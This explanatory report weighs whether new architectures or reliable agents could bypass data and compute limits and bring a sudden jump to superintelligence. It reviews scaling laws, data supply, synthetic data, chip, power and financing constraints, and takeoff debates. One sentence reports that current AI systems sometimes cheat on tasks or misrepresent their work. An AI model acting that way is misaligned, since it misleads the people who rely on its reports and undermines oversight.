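# Could new architectures or reliable AI agents overcome the limits of data and compute and bring a sudden jump to superintelligence?

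## The question, the two limits and the two kinds of sudden jump

Artificial superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field, and it does not exist yet. Developers have improved AI mainly by training larger models on more data with more computing power ("compute"), and both inputs may become scarce. A technical advance, such as a new design for the underlying networks or AI systems reliable enough to work alone for long stretches, might get around the shortage. It is harder to say whether such an advance could also lead suddenly to superintelligence.

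### How a language model learns

The leading AI systems are built around large language models. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, determine what the model produces. The model's architecture is the plan for how the layers connect and pass information along. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention picks out the parts of the input that matter most at each point.

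In pre-training, the first and largest stage, developers feed the network a vast amount of text split into tokens, each about four-fifths of an English word. The network predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely next time. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

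The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. People sometimes judge the outputs, but in mathematics and programming an automatic check can do it, such as a test that the code must pass. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. The model writes out attempts at a problem, the check scores each one, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. Models trained this way tend to write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so each run also uses more compute. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics but doubts that it will spread to everything else.

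An agent is a model plus software that lets it work on a task over many steps. The model makes a plan, uses a tool such as a web browser or a code editor, reads the result and decides what to do next. Reliability matters more for an agent than for a model giving a single answer, because an early mistake can spoil the later steps.

### Why data and compute became the worry

Developers decide how large a model to train, and on how much text, with the help of scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. A common form is

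L = E + a/Nˣ + b/Dʸ

where L is the error at predicting text, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no amount of training removes. Researchers find the remaining constants by fitting the formula to many smaller runs. The exponents usually come out somewhere near 0.3, and at exactly 0.3 it takes about ten times as much data to halve the last term.

A bigger model trained on the same text soon gains very little, because the two terms add and its error can never fall below E + b/Dʸ. Developers therefore try to increase model size and data together. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so if they scale both equally, a hundredfold increase in compute lets them train a model ten times larger but requires ten times as much text.

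*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projects that developers will be training on roughly the whole usable stock of public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032. This is the data limit, the point at which useful new training data grows too slowly to sustain the pace of progress. According to the formula, each further addition to the model improves it less, so progress slows gradually rather than stopping dead, as the popular name "data wall" suggests.

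The compute limit is the point at which chips, power, money or building time hold back the growth of computing power for AI. Companies need compute to train models, to run finished models for their users and to test research ideas. The compute used for testing ideas, called experiment compute, becomes important if AI systems take over the research, because even a million automated researchers would make little progress without it.

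Scaling laws predict a model's error at guessing text, which is only loosely related to its skill at law or chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, so a model's abilities may not improve smoothly even when its error falls smoothly.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collect the figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* At Anthropic, a leading developer, the AI share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people giving only broad oversight, and by August it did 26%. The best systems can finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up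 from tasks that take a few seconds in 2023. An automated pipeline has generated research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. The systems also have real weaknesses. They sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 that gave agents the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents could do the engineering, but they did not recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start over.

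### Two kinds of sudden jump

People use "sudden jump" to mean two things. The first is a discontinuity, a single step far above what the earlier trend predicted. Its size can be measured in years of progress at the old rate. If the best score on some broad measure of capability has risen by 10 points a year, and one new system then scores 50 points above its predecessor, that is a discontinuity of about five years. Human researchers could produce one without help from AI, and progress might then return to 10 points a year.

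An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It doesn't require any single large step. Suppose each system in a series is better than the last by the same modest amount, and the first improvement takes twelve months, the second six, the third three and the fourth six weeks. Four years of progress at the original pace would then take less than two years. The intervals shrink because each system does more of the work of building the next.

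Chan and colleagues think this could happen through software alone, because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while new chips and data centres take years. This kind of feedback isn't new, since engineers have long used better chips to run better chip-design tools. But AI may differ in how much of the work it does in making its successor.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI helps to improve AI, even if humans still do nearly all the work or the gains fizzle out. By that definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way, but this is little evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will follow.

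### From Good to Christiano

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which describes a hypothetical machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, this machine could design a better one, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". He also guessed that the first such machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry. But his argument doesn't show that later improvements would stay large or come quickly. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress can become very slow without ever stopping.

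Much of the disagreement in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) was about that gap. The book collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. "Foom" is their informal name for a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months, weeks or days, though Yudkowsky added that his argument would still hold if the jump took two years.

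Yudkowsky based his case on a difference between self-improving AI and earlier processes. Natural selection improved brains, and brains improved technology, but neither process did much to redesign itself. An AI that rewrites its own design improves its ability to make further improvements. He expected this process either to stall, because each improvement does too little to make the next one possible, or to keep accelerating. Smooth progress between these extremes would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he saw no reason to expect that.

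He distinguished this loop from other sources of abrupt change. A few final changes to a design might make a huge difference, as may have happened between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and us. An AI might suddenly gain far more computing power, or researchers might work out how to use hardware that their theories hadn't let them exploit. The two kinds of jump can also combine, because any of these discontinuities could push a slow self-improver over the threshold and set off the explosion, as adding enough uranium makes a reactor critical.

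Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 set out a plan for computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have ever been so far ahead, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. It had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. A self-improvement loop would have to be very strong to overcome the effects that damp it.

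Yudkowsky thought the failure happened because Engelbart's tools did not change the engineers' own brains. His reply is stronger now that AI does part of the research itself. But the systems of 2026 come from companies with thousands of researchers and enormous data centres, which looks more like the accumulation Hanson described than a lone program rewriting itself on a small cluster.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended the gradualist view, mainly by arguing that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already change the world. He also proposed a test, quoted by the research group AI Impacts. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and likewise if an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. Takeoff is fast if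 the slower doublings don't come first.

Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff involves rapid growth, since doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with around 3% for the world economy recently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for those lasting anywhere from months to years, so much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate in Bostrom's terms. Although Christiano leaned towards a slow takeoff, he still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on the dispute.

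The test measures economic output rather than capability, which is a drawback for the present question. Factories, regulators and habits delay an invention's effect on the economy. A system could therefore outperform every human expert for some time before the growth statistics changed much. Conversely, output might rise abruptly after a gradual rise in capability.

### The argument in four premises

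The claim that escaping the limits would bring a sudden jump to superintelligence needs four premises:

1. Present methods run short of data or compute before they reach superintelligence.
2. A new architecture, or agents reliable enough to work for long periods without correction, would remove the shortage.
3. Removing it would give a large gain in capability at once, or would start a self-feeding loop of AI research.
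4. The gain would reach superintelligence before another limit binds.

One difficulty with the second premise is that shortages of data and compute call for different remedies. Agents can produce their own training material by attempting tasks that a computer can check, but this takes a lot of compute. An architecture that learns more from each token might also need more computation per token. Either advance could therefore turn a data shortage into a compute shortage. Some fields also have more checkable tasks than others. Chan and colleagues point out that AI research offers quick feedback on whether a change worked, while progress in biology may depend on slower and costlier evidence from the real world.

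The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because escaping a limit is not enough to produce a jump. Suppose, as an invented example, that effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software) has been growing tenfold a year, and a data shortage cuts this to threefold. After two years, it has grown ninefold instead of a hundredfold. If a remedy then only restores the old growth rate, there is no jump, and progress continues from a lower base. If it also recovers all the lost ground at once, effective compute rises about elevenfold, which is roughly one year of progress at the old rate. That would be noticeable, but nowhere near enough for superintelligence unless superintelligence was already close. A much larger step would need either a large unused reserve, such as hardware that a new method could exploit far better than the old one, or the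 feedback loop.

On the fourth premise, factors other than data and compute can also slow research. Chan and colleagues note that good ideas get harder to find, that some tasks may be hard to automate, and that a single training run can take three months or more. Ord does not expect explosive growth to continue forever either, and treats the steepest mathematical models as describing only a limited period. The main question is whether the growth ends just above human level or many orders of magnitude higher.

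A sudden jump doesn't require an escape from the limits either. The loop that Chan and colleagues describe could begin with transformers and today's training methods, if these get good enough at AI research before data or compute runs short. Steady scaling might also reach superintelligence without a jump, in which case the first premise is false. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole argument about 24%. That figure excludes the chance of a sudden jump that begins before either limit is reached, which would have to be added.

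## The data limit and the ways around it

### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the internet from web statistics. Google's index covers about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token is about four bytes, so the index holds a little over 400 trillion tokens. When they allowed for the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

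Much of this text is too low in quality to be useful for training. Filtering experiments suggest that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it after removing duplicates. But they can train on the good text several times, which may increase the effective supply as much as fivefold. With both adjustments, Villalobos and colleagues estimate the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

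In 2024 the largest known training sets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a 15-trillion-token set would grow to 300 trillion in about three and a half years. The full projection gives 2028 as the median year for reaching that size. The date moves a year earlier if developers use five times more text per weight than would minimise the cost of training. Many do this because a small model with more training is cheaper to run.

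The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a much lower figure, about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, and training sets are already close to that. The thirtyfold difference probably comes from a stricter standard of quality and no allowance for repetition. Estimates of the raw total differ less. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl, the free web archive behind most training sets, at over 100 trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues had estimated 130 trillion.

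According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute that developers spend on pre-training grows fourfold. Private posts and messages come to roughly two quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using them all would delay the limit by only about a year and a half, and it would gravely violate people's privacy. Ten million people writing all day for a year would produce about 70 trillion words, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Video is plentiful, but a single frame carries less meaning than a paragraph, and researchers still need better ways to learn from it.

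### What happens when only the model grows

The scaling law from the previous section usually appears in this notation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which a team at DeepMind trained over 400 models. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine which word a writer will choose. A/N^α is the error added because the model is too small to represent every pattern, and B/D^β is the error added because there is too little text to learn every pattern from.

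The team used the formula to build Chinchilla, which was a quarter the size of its predecessor Gopher but was trained on four times as much data. It outperformed Gopher with the same compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later corrected mistakes in one of the original fits and still supported the main advice, which is to increase model size and data equally.

To see what a data shortage does, suppose E is 1.70, the other two terms start at 0.20 each, and both exponents are 0.3, so that a tenfold increase in N or D halves its term. These numbers are invented for illustration.

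| Model size | Error if the data stay fixed | Error if the data grow equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 10× | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 100× | 1.95 | 1.80 |
| 1,000× | 1.93 | 1.75 |
| unlimited | 1.90 | 1.70 |

A hundredfold increase in compute is enough to train a model 100 times larger on the old text, with an error of 1.95. The same compute could instead train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text, with an error of 1.90. A model trained only on the old text could not get below 1.90, however large it was.

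Kim and colleagues tried this with real models, training larger and larger ones on the same 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted, meaning it memorised its training text instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling the weights towards zero and makes memorising harder. Larger models then kept improving, and their errors followed the curve 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of weights in billions. This gives an error of 3.60 for 300 million weights, 3.51 for 600 million and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. On this curve, a model a thousand times larger than the 1.4 billion one would lower the error by less than 0.04.

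The exponent there is about three times the usual one, so the standard formula can give misleading results when text is scarce. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also finds that the standard formula fits badly in this case and that a formula linking the two terms fits better. There is a floor in both cases, but its height depends on how well people train the model.

### Repeating the same text

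The simplest response is to train on the same text in several complete passes, called epochs. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) showed that extra epochs help, with diminishing returns, and that adding program code can increase the usable data by a further factor of two.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text with fresh text in models of up to 361 million weights. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per weight. They predict that with only half a billion distinct tokens, a model of 164 million weights would give the best result after about five epochs, and that any further compute would make the result worse, whether used for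 a larger model or more epochs.

The limit Chai and Xiong found may depend on their training recipe, since they used only one. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that strong weight decay cuts the overfitting term by about 70%. Kim and colleagues went further with ensembles, training several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. This helps because each model picks up somewhat different patterns. Five models of 1.4 billion weights did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would raise this to 5.17 times. The final system doesn't have to be huge, because one small model trained on the output of eight kept 83% of the benefit.

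These experiments used between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, while the largest training sets have over 10 trillion. Kim and colleagues' curves suggest that the saving persists as data grow, but extending them to that scale is a long extrapolation. Even if it persists, a fivefold saving would equal less than two years of growth at the old rate of 2.4-fold a year.

### Training on text that models write

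AI systems can produce as much text as anyone wants. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But it is unclear whether this text contains anything a new model can learn.

When each generation of models trains on the output of the one before, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this effect, now known as model collapse, in 2023. Suppose a fact appears once in every million sentences, and a model writes a million sentences for its successor to train on. There is a 37% chance that none of them includes the fact, so the successor can't learn it or pass it on. Over successive generations, rare phrases gradually drop out while common ones survive.

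The usual remedy is to keep the human text in the training data, so that every generation trains on the rare facts again. Villalobos and colleagues list several papers in which this reduced the damage. Kim and colleagues tested the idea by having a model with 300 million weights generate text, then training a new model of the same size from scratch on both that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model clearly beat the old one, and its error about matched the lowest they predicted for a single model of unlimited size.

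This seems odd, since all of the first model's information came from the original text. Kim and colleagues suggest that the second model combines the patterns the first model learned with others it learns itself, much like an ensemble of two models. If so, generated text helps a model learn more from the human text, but the human text still limits how much it can learn.

Choosing better text has made training much more efficient so far. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, researchers trained small models on combinations of training recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. The newest collection cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score twelvefold compared with the oldest, while the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Larger models may benefit less from careful selection because they have spare capacity for mediocre text.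 Most of these collections are also selected from the same web archive, so further filtering can bring only limited gains. The test did not include synthetic data, so it doesn't show whether synthetic data could bring further gains once filtering no longer does.

### Checked answers and training environments

Verifiable rewards get around part of this problem because the check supplies information that the training text lacks. A proof checker can confirm an argument that no human has written down. AlphaZero had already shown how far this approach can go by learning chess and Go from games against itself. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open model that was trained with verifiable rewards and reasoned about as well as the leading closed models. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* argues that each big advance opened up a new source of data: labelled images,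 then the web, then human ratings, and most recently automatic checks.

Reinforcement learning only works if the model sometimes succeeds, because training needs a success to reinforce. If one attempt in 100 is correct, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success. If one attempt in a million is correct, all 300 will almost certainly fail and the model will learn nothing from the problem. Companies still buy so many human examples partly because these raise the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and marking schemes, and that models then make hundreds or thousands of attempts per task.

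Developers also build training environments, which are simulated workplaces with a task, tools and an automatic score. In some, an agent has to recreate a complex piece of existing software, and its version is scored against the original. In others, the agent has to fix a bug in a program. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* explains that developers can check the fix with the program's existing tests and with new ones that a model writes for that bug, since writing the tests is usually easier than fixing the bug. Developers often choose what to train on by looking at benchmark results, so models can get very good at the format of the benchmarks and still disappoint users.

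These methods have already made up for some of the shortage. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality text, but that reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. That counts against the premise that present methods will run out of data before they reach superintelligence, at least in fields where results are easy to check.

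### How far checking reaches

Mathematics and code are unusual because a computer can check an answer quickly and cheaply. A computer can also confirm that a contract contains the required clauses, but not that the contract will hold up in a dispute five years from now. Experts can write marking schemes for such work, and another model can apply them, but then training rewards whatever that model scores highly, whether or not the work is good. Researchers hope to train verifier models for fields that are hard to check, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this approach as largely theoretical.

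Developers would not need a way to check a model's work in every field if skills learned in one field carried over to others. Forethought judges that this transfer is still fairly limited. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but much less material that shows good judgement about which research to pursue. If transfer stays weak, automating AI research could require recordings or training environments for most parts of the job, and Forethought accepts that this might cause a significant delay.

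It is more optimistic about what happens afterwards, because learning methods carry over to new tasks much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess is no good at Go, but AlphaZero's method can learn either game. Automated researchers could therefore develop a more efficient learning method on digital tasks and then apply it to other work. This seems plausible, but only once AI can do the research.

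AI research falls between coding and the harder fields. Its advantage over biology is the quick feedback that Chan and colleagues point to. Suppose a small training experiment takes a day and an experiment on living cells takes three weeks. In a year, an AI researcher could go through 365 rounds of experiments, each informed by the last, while a biologist could go through 17. Running thousands of cell experiments at once would produce more data but not more rounds. Biology also has enormous genome databases, but researchers can't tell from them whether a new drug will work in a patient. A system could therefore become superhuman at AI research well before it is superhuman at medicine. Even in AI research, quick experiments help only to the extent that results from small models predict how large ones will behave.

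Better-than-human systems also create a new data problem. Until now, developers have improved their data largely by extracting skills that people already have. Once AI surpasses the best experts, it has to construct better examples itself, such as by thinking about a problem for a long time and training its successor on the result. A technique that AI has just invented poses a similar problem because there are no tutorials or programs to learn it from, whereas today's models learned about the transformer from a huge number of them.

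Forethought expects both problems to slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it, because they should lengthen each step by about the same proportion. If the steps would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they become 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates. The argument depends on that proportion staying constant. If each round of better data were twice as hard to produce as the previous one, all three steps would take 12 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant slowdown, but nobody has data on it, because no AI has yet had to teach its successors a whole field that humans don't know.

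### Learning from the world

Systems can also learn from real work. Villalobos and colleagues think AI will probably have to learn from users, sensors or experiments at some point if it is to know more about the world than people do.

Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, four months would yield about 300 years of experience. That would be more than enough for a learner as efficient as a human, though present methods might need far more. The larger obstacle may be getting permission from companies, because their data often protect them from competitors. Forethought suggests that AI developers could pay very high prices or train a separate system for each company, and it guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion. That assumes a great deal of cooperation from firms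 and employees, even though many employees would be helping to replace themselves. The recordings would also show only what people already do. An AI might still have to wait ten years to find out whether a new material lasts that long, unless it found a reliable way to speed up the test.

### What a child's learning shows

Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in around 200 million tokens by adulthood. Dwarkesh Podcast compares this with the tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train a leading model. The model therefore gets at least 50,000 times, and perhaps a million times, as much text.

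Evolution must have given the child a head start, but the human genome is too small to hold a trained network the size of a leading AI model. The genome contains at most about 3 gigabytes, while the model's weights take up terabytes. The genome could still hold a good learning method, along with drives that direct a baby's attention to useful things.

Children also come to any task with years of other experience. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game, so players could no longer recognise things such as ladders and monsters. People then took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Most of these changes had little effect on a learning program tested on a similar game, because it had never relied on prior knowledge of such objects. For the same reason, it is unfair to compare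 a teenager's driving lessons with a self-driving car's entire training.

Estimates of how much data the senses provide depend on how one counts a stream in which each moment is nearly the same as the last. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that the senses bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, while *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that they could match or exceed a leading model's training set. In a comment on that essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes notes that people born blind are about as capable as anyone else, although he thinks vision makes up over 99% of sensory data. So the volume of sensory data probably doesn't explain most of the gap, though touch and movement could still matter a lot.

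A head start also doesn't explain why models need so many examples of each new skill even after pre-training, when an educated adult can learn another programming language from one book. Models learn much faster from examples in their prompt than from training, but among other weaknesses, they don't keep what they learn this way unless developers train them on it.

Size is another possible explanation for how efficiently the brain learns, but according to the scaling law, it can account for only a small part of the difference. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, compared with perhaps 5 trillion weights in a leading model. In the invented example above, making the model infinitely large removes one of the two 0.20 terms. The data term could then double without raising the total error, so the model would need only a tenth as much text. Dwarkesh Podcast gets about the same answer with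 the constants from the Chinchilla paper. That tenfold saving is far short of the factor of 50,000, though the formula may not hold for models that large.

The child is therefore good evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, but not that anyone is close to building it. It also doesn't show that AI needs this efficiency to be useful, because a company can train a model once, at great expense, and run it billions of times. People disagree about how much compute efficient learning would need. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI could eventually run and learn on a single gaming chip. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that most ways of closing the gap will need more compute than today's systems use.

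That disagreement affects how large any jump would be. If a new method needed a thousandth of the text and no extra computation per token, developers in the invented example could use the same compute to train a model about 32 times larger on about a 32nd of the text. The error would fall from 2.10 to 1.84, which would otherwise take a thousandfold increase in compute, or about five years of growth at fourfold a year. If the method needed ten times as much computation per token, the immediate gain would be equivalent to a little over three years of that growth. If it needed a thousand times as much, it would remove the data limit but bring no immediate gain, and further progress would depend entirely on getting more compute.

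## The compute limit: chips, power, money and time

### How fast compute is growing

Most public data on AI compute comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3. The table combines Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, with the group's more detailed estimates.

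| What is growing | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest language-model training runs | 5× since 2020 (range 4× to 6×) | Epoch AI estimates, with little data on closed models since early 2025 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× since 2024, after about 6× in 2023 | Estimates from financial reports and company disclosures |
| Installed computing power worldwide | 3.3× since 2022 | Epoch AI estimates |
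| OpenAI's computing power | about 4× in both 2024 and 2025 | Estimates from electricity figures that OpenAI published |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 3.5× | Estimates |
| Capital spending by five large cloud companies | 1.7× since 2023 | Company accounts |

The installed total has grown faster than recent sales only because of the surge in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to that rate. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth is slowing further, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

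Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, partly because the leading developers have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20%, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and pass 80% in five. Soon after that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

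### Training, experiments and users

The training run that produces a released model uses a small part of a developer's compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, about $500 million of it on final runs. At the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12% of this kind of spending. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. These are shares of money, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

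In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference (running models for users), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). User demand can exceed supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that paying Anthropic customers ran into usage limits and outages because the company did not have enough servers.

The size of the largest training run is therefore a poor guide to whether compute is short. A developer that raised the final run's share of its research compute from 10% to 50% could make the run five times larger without adding chips. That equals a year of growth at the recent rate, but all other research would lose almost half its compute. Conversely, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even as its yearly spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

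### Chips and memory

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It is short of production lines for its most advanced chips and of capacity for CoWoS, a packaging process that joins processors and memory into one unit. In July 2026 its chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Two months later, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) still reported shortages of both.

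TSMC is expanding as fast as it ever has. It plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026 and has nearly 25 building projects under way, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on its October earnings call. On the call, TSMC also announced an extra factory for 3-nanometre chips, the kind in shortest supply, but it won't start volume production until the first half of 2028.

Memory is another bottleneck, because an AI processor sits idle if data reach it too slowly. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron control well over 90% of the market for the main type of memory chip. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that SK Hynix had sold its entire 2026 output by October 2025. In April 2026 Samsung warned of "significant shortages" through at least 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. it-daily's *DRAM Shortage Looms as Major Memory Makers Reportedly Sell Out 2027 Capacity* cites a trade report, based on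 unnamed sources, that all three companies have committed their entire 2027 production.

These factories are sold out, but their output is still growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. That is more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also finds that capacity for running agents grew faster than raw computing power, 4.6-fold in a year compared with 2.6-fold, because running agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips.

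Prices suggest that demand has grown even faster. By May 2026, renting an AI chip for an hour cost about 30% more than at the start of the year, although computing normally gets cheaper. The shortage limits how much growth can speed up over the next year or two, but it has not stopped growth.

### Electricity and construction

A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses as much electricity as about a million American homes. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more work per watt. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis holds the capacity record, with the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100 chips.

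Epoch AI's list of planned sites has no larger one until Google's Goodnight reaches 2 million in October 2027. Meta's Hyperion should then reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The seven-month trend would give a little over 5 million by that date, so the plans are only three or four months behind it. Companies can also spread a training run over several sites, which makes the size of the largest one less important.

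Gigawatt sites take about two years to build, so developers would have to start building around now for one to reach full power at the end of 2028. This timing is approximate because Epoch AI dates the projects from satellite images, permits and company statements.

Larger projects also take longer, and Epoch AI argues that this alone will slow the growth of compute. A developer can buy up to a billion dollars' worth of chips in about six months, but a data centre that costs several billion dollars takes one to two years, and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project. Investors want to see the return on one stage before they pay for a much bigger one, so a delay in one stage also postpones the next. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI made this estimate, and that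 amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but the added delays would push this back to about 2035.

Events since then have not closely followed this pattern. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Determined companies can also build much faster than usual. xAI, now part of SpaceX, finished the first Colossus in 122 days. The argument looks stronger for chip factories. TSMC has known about the demand for years, but the factory it is adding is still more than a year from production.

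### Who pays

Total AI investment was heading for about $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Much of the money comes from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI calculates that their capital spending is growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations grows about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake that cash around the third quarter of 2026, though Oracle had already passed that point and Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026).

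These companies are still profitable, and they are turning to debt, share sales and leases (FactSet, 2026). Younger companies can borrow too. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion to an expansion that Anthropic had announced when its sales were below $9 billion a year. A separate company borrows $34.5 billion of this to buy over a gigawatt of Google's chips, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt. The main part of that protected debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%.

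Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The example also weakens the lead-time argument, because lenders paid for the data centres before construction began instead of waiting for results. But this financing relies on a few suppliers whose own sales depend on AI. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, Broadcom could lose orders and have to pay out on its guarantees at the same time.

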